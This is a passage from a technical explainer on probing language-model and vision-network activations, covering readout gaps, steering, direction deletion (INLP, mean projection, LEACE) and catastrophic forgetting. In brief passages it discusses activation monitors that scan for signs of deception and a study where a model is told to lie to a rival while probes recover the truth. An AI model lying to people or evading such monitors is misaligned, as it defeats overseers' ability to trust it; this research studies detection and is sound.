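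The assumptions contradict the model that the theorem is about. In the same analysis, R is a deterministic function of C, because a transformer with fixed weights computes the same hidden vector every time it processes the same context. C and S therefore determine ζ, which is the position of R along v minus μ_S. This means ζ can't be normally distributed noise that is independent of C and S, because a quantity they determine can be independent of them only if it is constant.

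The upper bound also can't distinguish a head that hides the answer from one that reveals it. Given the context, the model's choice of next token depends only on its output probabilities and a random draw, so the token adds no information about S. I(S; Z | C) is therefore zero for any head, even if the model answers every sensitive question correctly. The unconditional quantity I(S; Z) could distinguish the two heads, but it wouldn't necessarily be small for a head that ignores v, because the answer might also be encoded in ξ, along directions that the head uses.

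The argument from Wv = λ**1** does not depend on these assumptions. It shows that activations can contain information that has no effect on the head's output probabilities, but not that unlearning methods work this way. Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained new decoders on the hidden states of unlearned models and recovered supposedly forgotten text. This is evidence that the information survived, but not that it lay along a direction to which the head is insensitive. To check that, one could multiply W by the difference between the average activations for two answers. If all the entries of the result are nearly equal, the difference has little effect on the output probabilities.

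### Answers lost in decoding

Besides the wrong early tokens and rejected formats mentioned earlier, a language model can fail to output the right answer because the right token ranks second, or because it ranks first but random sampling picks a different token.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight unmodified language models 500 factual questions each. They define the *selection margin* as the score of the right answer's first token minus the score of its strongest competitor. Whenever this margin was negative, they moved the final hidden vector along the right token's weight vector until its projection on that direction matched the median for the model's successful answers. The right token then ranked first in 83.0 to 92.2 percent of failures, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.6 percent after a move of the same size in a random direction.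 Increasing the projection on this one direction was therefore usually enough to correct the ranking, but the edit uses the right answer, so its success doesn't show that the model already had the answer.

They also found something that works like a class bias. Multiplying the average hidden vector by W gives each token a baseline score that is the same for every question. This baseline favored the wrong token in 66.9 to 82.1 percent of failures, and common tokens tended to have higher baselines. But removing the direction associated with token frequency put the right token first in only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of failures. Unlike the errors in BiasShift, most of these errors could not be repaired so simply.

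A single sampled answer can make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. If a model gives an answer a probability of 2 percent, one draw will almost always miss it, but 64 independent draws have about a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of producing it at least once. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned models on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and scored whether the models' answers implied the true ones. The unlearning method NPO lowered the score for single answers from 26.7 to 18.6, but the score over 64 sampled answers fell only from 84.3 to 75.9. Another method, RMU, lowered the single-answer score to 17.4 but raised the 64-sample score to 96.7. Some of these hits may be lucky guesses, which also become more likely with more attempts. A model that never learned the answers would therefore be a useful comparison.

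A correct first token often doesn't lead to a correct answer. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit during generation, the first token was right in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5 to 38.0 percent. A token such as "New" can begin the names of many places. A probe trained to predict the first token therefore measures something easier than producing the whole answer.

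Scores at the first output position are also a poor measure of whether a model can answer if it doesn't begin with the answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base models in this study often began with a narrating word instead. Ruscio and Thompson therefore put three examples before each question and checked that at least 96.3 percent of each model's fully correct answers began with an accepted token.

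### Applying the model's own head

*LM-head readout* separates a wrong ranking from a failure in decoding. The experimenter takes the hidden state at the position just before the answer, applies the model's own final normalization and output head, and checks whether the right answer scores highest among the candidates. This requires no trained probe, no sampling and no search through generated text. If H is the accuracy of this readout, then the readout gap splits into

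P − O = (P − H) + (H − O)

P − H is how much better a new linear classifier performs than the existing head. H − O is how much performance the model loses between ranking the candidates and giving its answer. As before, the probe and the head must choose among the same candidates.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, measured both H and O for Qwen2.5-3B on a task that required repeating a word from earlier in the prompt. The right word scored highest among about 50 candidates in 25.5 percent of trials, but it was the model's top token in only 20.0 percent. In the other 5.5 percent of trials, the right word beat the other candidates, but a token outside the candidate set scored higher.

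At the last layer, the readout should reproduce the model's own token scores, but it won't if the experimenter normalizes a state that the software has already normalized. Ruscio and Thompson made this mistake in an earlier version of their study. Their readout from the doubly normalized states matched the model's top token in 16 to 88 percent of test cases, compared with 96 to 100 percent after they corrected it. The error had also led them to report a division between model families, which they withdrew.

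*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a similar anomaly. For geography questions, readout accuracy at the last layer of a Qwen model was 0.2 percent, which the paper attributes to a normalization mismatch. If the state came from the last block, there should have been no mismatch, because the final normalization is made for that vector. A plausible explanation is that the normalization was applied twice.

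Researchers also apply the head to earlier layers, a technique known as the *logit lens*. The results are easy to misread because training fits the head only to the last layer's activations. As in the shuffled network, an earlier layer may encode the answer along different directions from the ones the head uses. Later layers then convert those directions into the ones the head uses.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the same paper found a readout accuracy of zero at layers 0 to 15 for all five kinds of question it tested. In one kind, the model had to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". At layer 5, passing the hidden state through a small trained network before the head raised accuracy on these questions from zero to 91 percent. A logistic regression probe scored above 93 percent at every layer, so a readout accuracy of zero doesn't mean that the information is absent.

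A classifier trained on labels can itself learn that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday", as long as the activations identify the last word of the prompt. So high accuracy at an early layer doesn't establish that the model has computed the answer by then.

### Probing the last layer when the answer is wrong

Karim and colleagues also trained linear probes on the last layer, using only trials in which the model had chosen a wrong candidate. In one task, the prompt assigned a word to KEY1, then filler text followed, then it assigned another word to KEY2, and after more filler it asked for the value of KEY1. In the other, the prompt gave a single key several values in turn and asked for the first. They ran 800 trials in each setting, and chance accuracy was about 2 percent.

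| Task | Filler length (tokens) | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe accuracy on wrong-candidate trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of KEY1 | 256 | 0.200 | 0.739 |
| Value of KEY1 | 512 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| First value of the key | 256 | 0.069 | 0.354 |
| First value of the key | 512 | 0.000 | 0.124 |

In most of the about 410 trials behind the 0.739 result, a linear probe recovered the right word from the last layer even though the head had ranked another word higher. Probes on the same trials scored only 0.019 on the input embeddings and 0.083 at a middle layer, so the information seems to become linearly readable at the answer position only in the later layers.

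That result is also the highest of the four. In the hardest setting, the probe was still well above chance, but it missed the right word in almost 88 percent of the wrong-candidate trials. Many of those errors may have happened because the information never reached the last layer in a usable form.

The 0.739 isn't an ordinary readout gap, because these trials were selected so that the head got every one wrong. A probe trained only on errors can also learn to avoid the head's first choice, which helps on these trials but would hurt on the ones the model got right. To measure how much a new head could improve the model overall, the experimenter would have to train and test the probe on all the trials.

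In this experiment, Karim and colleagues left the output head intact and copied activations from successful runs into failing ones. They found that late attention layers helped restore the right word, while late MLP layers, which process each position separately, pushed the model toward the wrong one. The mismatch thus arose in the layers that produce h, even though it appeared as a failure to read the right answer from h.

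## Should the probe be retrained after the intervention?

A refit probe tests whether any linear classifier can still get the label from the changed activations, while a carried-over probe tests whether the classifier that worked before the intervention still does. The carried-over probe can fail where a refit one succeeds, because the information can stay linearly readable but move to other directions, as it did in the shuffled network. An output head that the intervention leaves unchanged can fail for the same reason.

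### Changes that a refit probe can't detect

Suppose an intervention turns every activation vector h into

h′ = Ah + c

where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. The original probe computes the scores Vh + d. A new probe can use the weights and bias

V′ = VA⁻¹
d′ = d − VA⁻¹c

Its scores on the changed activations are

V′h′ + d′ = VA⁻¹(Ah + c) + d − VA⁻¹c = Vh + d

Every item gets exactly the scores it had before. The same argument works in reverse, so linear probes can produce the same sets of scores from either version of the activations, and the lowest possible training loss is the same. A refit probe that reaches this minimum will be as accurate as the original. The probe needs a bias term to cancel c, and its training must not penalize large weights, because VA⁻¹ can be much larger than V.

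The carried-over probe instead computes V(Ah + c) + d, which can differ greatly from the old scores. If the intervention only adds c, each class's score changes by the same amount for every item, just as BiasShift changes a head's score for one class.

In the following example, each activation vector has two numbers. The original probe uses the first number as its score and answers "cat" if it is positive and "dog" otherwise.

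| | Original | Shift by (−3, 0) | Rotation by 90° | First number set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Cat 2 | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Dog 1 | (−2, 1) | (−5, 1) | (−1, −2) | (0, 1) |
| Dog 2 | (−2, −1) | (−5, −1) | (1, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Right answers, carried-over probe | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Right answers, refit probe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

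A refit probe can correct for the shift by adding 3 to the first number, and for the rotation by using the second number instead. The last change is a projection, which has no inverse. Each cat now has the same activations as one of the dogs, so no classifier can get more than two of the four right. The carried-over probe scores 2 of 4 in all three cases, so its score doesn't distinguish the real loss from the harmless changes. A rotation by 180 degrees would lower its score to 0 of 4, although the classes would be as easy to separate as before.

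### Steering at the probed layer

Steering usually adds the same vector αv to the activations for every input, where v sets the direction and α the strength. This is the case where A is the identity and c = αv, so steering can't lower the accuracy of a properly trained refit probe at the steered layer. This holds for any vector, including a random one, so a finding that the representations there are intact follows from the algebra alone.

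This matters because the output can change drastically at the same time. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested whether a small Llama model could tell if a premise entailed or contradicted a second statement. The model always answered "entailment", so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. Adding a steering vector at layer 13 of 16, only for the kinds of question the model got wrong, raised accuracy on them to 100 percent. But also adding it for questions the model had been getting right lowered accuracy on those from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now answered "contradiction" where there was none. They concluded that the vector pushed the model toward one label and did not repair its reasoning. A refit probe at layer 13 would have missed the damage in the second experiment.

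The guarantee holds only if every item gets the same vector and there is no nonlinear step between the steering and the probe. In Yuan and Vlachos's first experiment, only contradictions got the vector, so a refit probe could have learned to detect the vector itself and scored higher than before. The second condition fails if the vector is added before the final normalization and the probe reads the activations after it, because the change then no longer has the form Ah + c.

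The carried-over probe's result can be just as predictable. Researchers often steer along a probe's own weight vector θ, scaled to length 1. The probe's score then changes from θ·h to

θ·(h + αθ/‖θ‖) = θ·h + α‖θ‖

so it rises by α‖θ‖ for every input, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything.

### Probing later layers

The result of retraining is uncertain only when the activations pass through further nonlinear layers after the intervention. Suppose two items have the values 1 and 2 in some coordinate, and steering subtracts 5. The new values, −4 and −3, still differ. If the next layer applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, both become 0 and that layer's output is the same for both items. In a transformer, the loss may be only partial, because each layer adds its output to its input, which can preserve the original difference.

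Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked the effect of steering across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model read short stories. They trained linear probes to predict how happy the model would rate a story, then steered along the probes' weight vectors. When they steered at layer 8 alone, probes showed the effect at that layer, but it disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings didn't change. When they steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. Probing only layer 8 would have given the wrong idea of the first intervention's effect on the model.

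Bigelow and colleagues suggest that later layers corrected for the single-layer change. Alternatively, a probe's weight vector may be a poor direction for steering. Suppose the activations are (s + n, n), where s is the quantity of interest and n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when s changes, the activations move along (1, 0). *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) compared the two kinds of direction in models that infer rules from examples in their input. The directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.06, and steering along the probe directions had no effect on the behavior under study. Bigelow and colleagues did succeed in steering at one layer when they used the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of stories.

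An intervention may also remain detectable after its signal on existing probes fades. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations at layer 16 of two language models and trained new probes at several depths to tell altered runs from unaltered ones. At layer 16, the probes correctly classified 95.8 percent of held-out runs for a Qwen model and 75.0 percent for a Mistral model. At layers 20 and 24, they correctly classified all 48 held-out runs for each model. These probes had a different task from Bigelow and colleagues', so the results don't conflict. The steering may stop affecting the happiness score while still changing the activations in other ways.

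### Deleting the probe's direction

Another common intervention removes the direction that a probe uses. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The edited activations have no component along ŵ, so a two-class probe carried over from before the edit gives every item the same score and is certain to fail. A refit probe is informative here because the edit isn't invertible and could destroy the label information in the activations.

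Researchers test whether a model needs the information the probe found by deleting the direction, letting the model continue its computation, and measuring its accuracy on its task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this method and treats a substantial drop in performance as evidence that the removed information contributes causally to the behavior. This inference assumes that deleting the direction removed the information.

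*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested that assumption in small transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2 models, and two kinds of recurrent network. Each network had four layers, with 128 activations per layer, and learned one of three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, composing permutations of three objects, or tracking how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang trained four networks for each combination of architecture and task, 60 in all. He or she then trained a probe for the correct task state, deleted the probe's direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on the edited activations.

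The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 networks. For the transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the edit. For Mamba on the bit task, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Deleting every direction used by a multiclass probe also left the label readable.

Jiang explains this with a label y that the activations contain twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first copy, deleting it leaves (0, y), and a refit probe can use the second. If the rest of the model relies on the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. If it relies on the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it may need the information. Both results occurred: deleting one direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third on the bracket task, but by at most 4.9 percent on the other two tasks. Jiang concludes that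 the size of the drop, whether large or near zero, doesn't show whether a model needs the information unless a refit probe confirms that the information is gone.

The two-copy example depends on the probe using only one copy. A probe that gave both copies equal weight would have the direction (1, 1), and deleting that direction would turn every vector into (0, 0). More generally, deleting a probe's direction removes a two-class label only if the difference between the two class averages lies along that direction. When the cosine between the probe's direction and that difference is 0.06, the deletion leaves 99.8 percent of the distance between the averages.

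### Removing a label more thoroughly

If every class has the same average activation vector μ, a linear probe can't achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than a classifier that ignores the activations and gives every item the same scores. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average score, Vμ + d, which is the same for all classes. A classifier that gives every item the score Vμ + d therefore does at least as well as the probe.

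Three methods try to bring the activations to this state:

- *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) trains a linear classifier, deletes its directions, trains another on what remains, and repeats until the classifiers perform no better than chance.
- *Mean projection* computes the difference between each class's average and the average of all other items, and deletes all these directions at once. In a two-class problem, this is a single direction.
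- *LEACE* also makes the class averages equal, but chooses the edit that changes the activations as little as possible on average.

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to find directions to delete. On the bit and permutation tasks, deleting them removed 78 to 98 percent of the networks' advantage over chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9 percent. So the near-zero drops from deleting one direction had been misleading.

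Most of these removals took place after the last layer, where only a normalization and the output head remain. The head is itself a linear classifier, so if no linear probe can recover the label, the head should fail too, and a large drop is almost certain. The bracket task is a better test because the transformer's removal took place after the first layer. Deleting 32 directions removed 83 percent of the transformer's advantage, compared with 4 percent for random directions. This shows that the later layers relied on something in those 32 directions, but the directions may have contained more than the bracket depth.

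INLP often removes far more directions than necessary. On the bit task, it removed an average of 66 to 100 of the 128 directions, depending on the architecture, while mean projection would have removed only one direction because the label has two classes. Each extra direction may hold unrelated information that the model relies on. The random control checks for this damage.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared the three methods on BERT, an older language model. They removed grammatical information from its word vectors and measured how accurately it could still identify each word. Its accuracy before the edit was 94.12 percent. The table gives results for a word's grammatical relation (41 classes) and its broad part of speech (12 classes). Always guessing the most common class would be 11.44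 percent accurate for grammatical relation and 31.76 percent for part of speech.

| Information removed | Method | Directions deleted | Refit probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 76.77 → 9.73 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 76.77 → 14.33 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
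| Grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 74.65 → 14.33 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech | INLP | 240 | 92.44 → 33.91 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 92.44 → 24.06 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| Part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 92.01 → 25.87 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

All three methods brought the refit probe close to or below the accuracy of guessing, but their side effects differed. When INLP removed grammatical relations, word accuracy fell to 8.74 percent, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it even further, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Mean projection lowered word accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 0.1 for random directions, so most of that drop comes from the particular directions deleted. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct grammatical labels back to the edited vectors and retrained the part of the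 model that predicts words. Accuracy rose to about 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87 percent after INLP, which had evidently destroyed other useful information.

Even after a complete linear removal at one layer, later layers can make information left in nonlinear form readable by a linear probe. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced the INLP version of this test, removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. The new probes' accuracy was only about 6 to 13 points below normal. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found a similar recovery after deleting a probe direction associated with memorized text from layer four of a small language model. The probe's signal fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer and partly recovered by layer six. The model continued to recite the text, and its average log-probability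 per token fell by at most 0.116, or about an 11 percent drop in a typical token's probability.

### When a carried-over probe misleads

A probe trained on one set of activations can do much worse than chance on another, even when the information is still easy to read. Yuan and Vlachos trained probes on the early layers of language models to predict whether the model's answer would be right, then applied them to the late layers. The error rate was 86.1 percent for the Llama model and 86.3 percent for a Gemma model, where chance was 50 percent.

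An error rate of 86 percent on a two-way question means that reversing every prediction would make 86 percent of them right. Reversing the signs of the probe's weights and bias does this, so the late layers still contained the label in linear form. Yuan and Vlachos describe the result as a shift in the representation, and they caution that it may partly reflect a general change in the distribution of activations or the compression of late-layer activations into a few clusters. They also report that a nonlinear probe had an error rate of 83.4 percent. Reversing that probe's predictions would recover the label too, so its error rate doesn't support their conclusion that the information wasn't recoverable nonlinearly either.

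Measurements of how completely an edit removes a property have a similar problem. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained "validation probes" on BERT's ordinary activations and applied them to edited ones. If an edit had completely removed a property with two possible values, they expected the probe to give each value a probability of one half. INLP scored only 0.33 on a scale where 1 means complete removal. But this score measures the probe's confidence rather than its accuracy. A probe that gave "singular" a high probability for every edited noun would also produce a low score, even if nothing about the noun's number remained. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be low because their probes were never trained on edited activations. A probe retrained on those activations would show whether the property was still there.

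### Choosing a probe and reading disagreements

The first step is to write down what the intervention does at the probed layer. If it maps the activation h to Ah + c, with A invertible, the result of a retrained probe is known in advance, and the probe belongs at a later layer. If the intervention deletes or adds the probe's own direction, the result of the original probe, without retraining, is known in advance.

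Whether to retrain the probe depends on the claim being tested. The experimenter should retrain it to find out whether an intervention removed information, or whether a new head could restore accuracy. The original probe is the right choice for testing whether something already built on the old activations will keep working, such as a monitor that scans activations for signs of deception. It is also useful for finding where a representation has changed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied probes trained on base language models to versions of those models further trained as assistants. The probes still worked well at the positions of the text that the model was judging, but less well at the position where it gives its answer.

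Using both probes costs little more than using one, and their results can be read together.

| Refit probe | Carried-over probe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The label is still readable, and the old directions still work. |
| High | Low | The label is still readable, but its representation has shifted, turned or changed scale. |
| Low | Low | No linear classifier found the label. It may survive in nonlinear form or in another layer. |
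| Low | High | The refit probe is faulty, or its training items don't represent the test items. |

If the refit probe does worse than the carried-over one, the difference can't reflect real damage, because the best refit probe must do at least as well as both the carried-over probe and the model's own head.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model received a secret bit, 0 or 1, with instructions to tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the bit on conversations with the ally and tested them on conversations with the rival, using 14 variants of the instructions. A probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random item with a 1 higher than a random item with a 0, so chance is 0.5. For one variant, a probe trained on that variant had an AUROC of 0.080, while a probe carried over from another set of instructions had an AUROC of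 0.986.

The model's weights were the same throughout, and both probes scored perfectly on held-out conversations with the ally. In those conversations, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always identical, so the training labels can't determine which one a probe learns. In conversations with a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the answer the model should give ranks the true bits backwards. In other models playing a version of this game, probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the rival conversations. A refit probe therefore needs training examples from every condition in which the experimenter will test it.

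When the refit probe does better, the difference can be measured. If C₁ is the carried-over probe's accuracy after the intervention, then

P₀ − C₁ = (P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − C₁)

The carried-over probe's drop is the sum of the loss that remains after refitting and the loss that refitting repairs. For the model with further training on coding in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the drop was 0.150, of which refitting repaired 0.078 and left 0.072. Someone who used only the carried-over probe would have reported about twice as much damage to the representation as someone who refit it.

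To see what kind of change caused the repairable part, the experimenter can keep the old weights and retrain only the bias. If this restores the accuracy, a constant shift is enough to explain the disagreement. In the cat and dog example, a new bias fully corrects the shift, but the rotated probe stays at 2 of 4 whatever the bias.

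## Does training on new tasks erase old features?

A neural network that learns one task and then trains only on another usually gets much worse at the first. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and it is a central problem in *continual learning*, where one network learns a series of tasks without retraining on all the old data.

Researchers developed the comparison of refit probes during a dispute about what a network loses when it is trained on new tasks. One group found that its features lose little. Another replied that they lose nearly everything the network had learned only from the old task.

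### Small drops in probe accuracy

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues measured representation forgetting, the drop in refit probe accuracy P₀ − P₁, over several series of tasks. In one series, they trained a network in turn on ImageNet, indoor scenes, bird species (the CUB dataset) and flowers. After each stage, they tested it on ImageNet again, with its old ImageNet head and with a new probe. Accuracy fell steeply with the old head and much less with the new probe.

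They also ran shorter versions with VGG-16 and larger images, in which the network went straight from ImageNet to either birds or scenes. Its initial ImageNet accuracy was 71.59 percent. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method that penalizes changes to the network's earlier outputs while it learns the new task.

| Second task | Training method | ImageNet accuracy, own head (%) | ImageNet accuracy, new probe (%) |
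|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Fine-tuning | 50.89 | 64.49 |
| Birds | LwF | 63.58 | 67.23 |
| Scenes | Fine-tuning | 53.56 | 66.39 |
| Scenes | LwF | 65.27 | 67.98 |

LwF beat fine-tuning by about 12 points in both cases when measured by the network's own accuracy, but by less than three points when measured by probe accuracy. Davari and colleagues concluded that LwF hardly reduces the loss of ImageNet knowledge and mainly helps at the output.

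The contrast was sharper on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, with a separate head for each task. A ResNet-18 scored 82.2 percent on the first task after learning it and 20.8 percent after learning the other nine, but a new probe on the final network scored 64.8 percent. If a probe on the original network would have matched its head, 17.4 points of the 61.4-point output drop came from lower probe accuracy and the other 44 from a larger readout gap. Output accuracy also barely reflected the benefit of a wider network. Quadrupling the width raised final output accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 21.2 percent, but raised probe accuracy by 5.7 points, to 70.5 percent.

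Davari and colleagues concluded that in many common cases, features "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information", but one of their results suggests a different reading. When the network learned from the data as a stream, its accuracy on the first task was only 18.6 percent right after learning it. At the end of the series, the network's accuracy on that task was 12.2 percent, while a new probe scored 39.8 percent. The probe can't have restored that higher accuracy, because the network had never shown it. Some of the difference may come from the probe's longer training, but the network may also have learned features from the later tasks that help with the first.

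### Counting from where the probe started

Hess and colleagues based their reply on this second possibility. Before a network has trained on its sixth task, its output head for that task scores at chance. A probe for the same task already does much better, because features learned for the first five tasks are useful for the sixth. Training on the sixth task therefore raises probe accuracy less than output accuracy, so forgetting the task later also lowers probe accuracy less.

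They proposed dividing the loss by the gain. If r_{i,j} is the accuracy on task j after the network has trained on tasks 1 to i, the *relative forgetting* of task j after n more tasks is

(r_{j,j} − r_{j+n,j}) / (r_{j,j} − r_{j−1,j})

The numerator is the accuracy lost since the network learned the task, and the denominator is the accuracy it gained by learning it. A value of 0 means the whole gain remains, and 1 means accuracy is back where it was before the task. This example uses invented numbers for a task with five classes.

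| | Before the task (%) | Right after it (%) | After later tasks (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own head | 20 | 90 | 25 | 65 | 65/70 = 0.93 |
| Refit probe | 68 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 20/22 = 0.91 |

The head's absolute drop is more than three times the probe's, yet both have lost over nine tenths of what the task added.

In the real experiments, Hess and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on the series of 19 tasks described earlier, from a benchmark called Split MiniImageNet, and held back a twentieth task. They repeated this for five random divisions of the classes. The head and the probe both lost nearly all of their gain on the sixth task and on most other tasks.

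The first few tasks were exceptions. For the first one in particular, the probe's relative forgetting leveled off after one or two further tasks, while the head's kept rising toward 1. Hess and colleagues' explanation is that the first task is the network's first chance to learn anything about images, so its gain includes features that every later task uses and so maintains. The figures above from Davari and colleagues all concern the first task in a series, where features look most durable. They also reported similar curves for the second, third and fifth tasks, but as absolute accuracies.

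Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* Over five runs, probe accuracy on the fifth task quickly fell back to where it was before the network trained on that task.

Relative forgetting becomes unstable when the gain is small. If a task adds two points and later training removes three, the ratio is 1.5. This instability affected Hess and colleagues' tests with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that learns general features and gains little from any one task. The ratio also doesn't measure how useful the features still are. In the invented example, someone training a new head can still reach 70 percent, whatever the probe scored before the task.

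### A network that skipped the task

A more direct way to test whether a network remembers a task is to compare it with a network that never learned the task. For each task j, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same series without task j, then fitted a probe for task j to both networks. The second network, the *exclusion baseline*, is an example of a *reference model*, a comparison model that never learned the material in question. The *exclusion difference* is the full network's probe accuracy minus the reference model's.

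| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference right after the task (points) | 23.4 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Difference after all 19 tasks (points) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Learning a task gave the full network an average advantage of 15.4 points over a network that had not trained on it, but this shrank to 1.0 by the end of the series. Almost all of the probe accuracy that seemed to show memory could therefore be achieved without training on the task. The first task had looked the best preserved, yet it has the smallest final difference. The features that survived from it were ones the other tasks also taught.

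Hess and colleagues say that the errors are too large to tell whether any advantage remains. All nine final differences are positive, but they are not nine independent pieces of evidence for an advantage, because every comparison uses the same fully trained networks. Even if the remaining advantage is real, it is only about 7 percent of the original.

A difference near zero means that having learned the task no longer helps a linear probe at the last layer. Traces could remain in earlier layers, or in a form that helps only when labels are scarce, since these probes had about 500 training images per class. The features may also still be useful for the task, because both probes may score well. For the same reason, unlearning research needs networks retrained without the target class. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe on such a network still reached 45.1 percent on that class.

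Comparison with the exclusion baseline also changes the assessment of LwF. In Hess and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with LwF kept a clear advantage on the sixth task over networks that had skipped that task, so the method protected some task-specific features. *Experience replay*, which mixes stored images from old tasks into the new training data, did less well by this measure. Storing up to 100 images per class reduced forgetting in both the head and the features, but the final exclusion difference stayed small.

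### What the lost features were worth

If the forgotten features were useful only for their own task, losing them wouldn't matter much for learning other tasks. To test this, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task, joined the copies' activations into one vector, and trained a probe on it. This *ensemble* learned exactly what the ordinary network learned but could not forget any of it.

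On the twentieth task, which no network had trained on, the ordinary network's probe ended 24.9 points above a probe on random weights, and the ensemble's ended 36.5 points above it. Excluding the gain from the first task, which both share, the ensemble improved almost three times as much as the ordinary network. A longer vector makes classes easier to separate, so the researchers also compressed the ensemble's vector to the ordinary length. The compressed version did slightly worse than the full one but still clearly beat the ordinary network, so the forgotten features had been useful beyond their own tasks.

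Measuring forgetting against a network trained on all the data at once would exaggerate it, because a network trained in stages may lack some features that it never learned. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*. They divided CIFAR-100 and a 100-class part of ImageNet into four random portions and trained on one portion after another. An ensemble of saved copies beat the ordinary network, but a network that kept training on all the portions seen so far did better still. Since the ensemble forgets nothing, they attribute the remaining gap to *co-observation*, meaning that some features are easier to discover when the network sees the data together.

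### Recovering accuracy in 2026

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) returned to the view that networks keep old knowledge and lose only access to it. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with no protection against forgetting, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000. They then froze the feature extractor and trained a new head on first-task images. The new head scored 0.415, or 75.7 percent of the original accuracy.

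The accuracy of zero probably overstates the collapse. Random guessing among ten classes would give 0.10, so the network was most likely choosing among all 100 classes, while the new head chose among only ten. When Davari and colleagues limited the choice to ten classes, accuracy fell to 20.8 percent. Trivedi and Melwani list the original accuracy as 0.630 elsewhere, and by that figure the new head recovered only 66 percent of it.

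Their probes at each block of the network show where the loss occurred.

| Block | Probe right after the first task | Probe after all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.468 |

A separate readout of the last-layer activations also scored 0.468, about five points more than the new head. Both are linear classifiers for the same classes on the same frozen features, so their best possible score is the same. The head of a ResNet-18 takes only the last-layer activations as input, which contradicts Trivedi and Melwani's suggestion that the new head suffers from interference because it combines features from all layers. They report no training settings for either classifier, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but it is most likely that the new head was less well trained. If so, 0.468 is the better estimate of what a new head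 can achieve.

The experiment had no network that skipped the first task, so these numbers can't show whether the network remembered features from that task or the tasks share them. The early blocks are weak evidence of memory even apart from this. Their probes improved while the network trained on other classes, so at least the improvement came from those classes. The last block lost 14.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that forgetting is a failure of access rather than erasure. Trivedi and Melwani also argue from the accuracy of saved copies of the network, which didn't fall, but training one copy doesn't change another.

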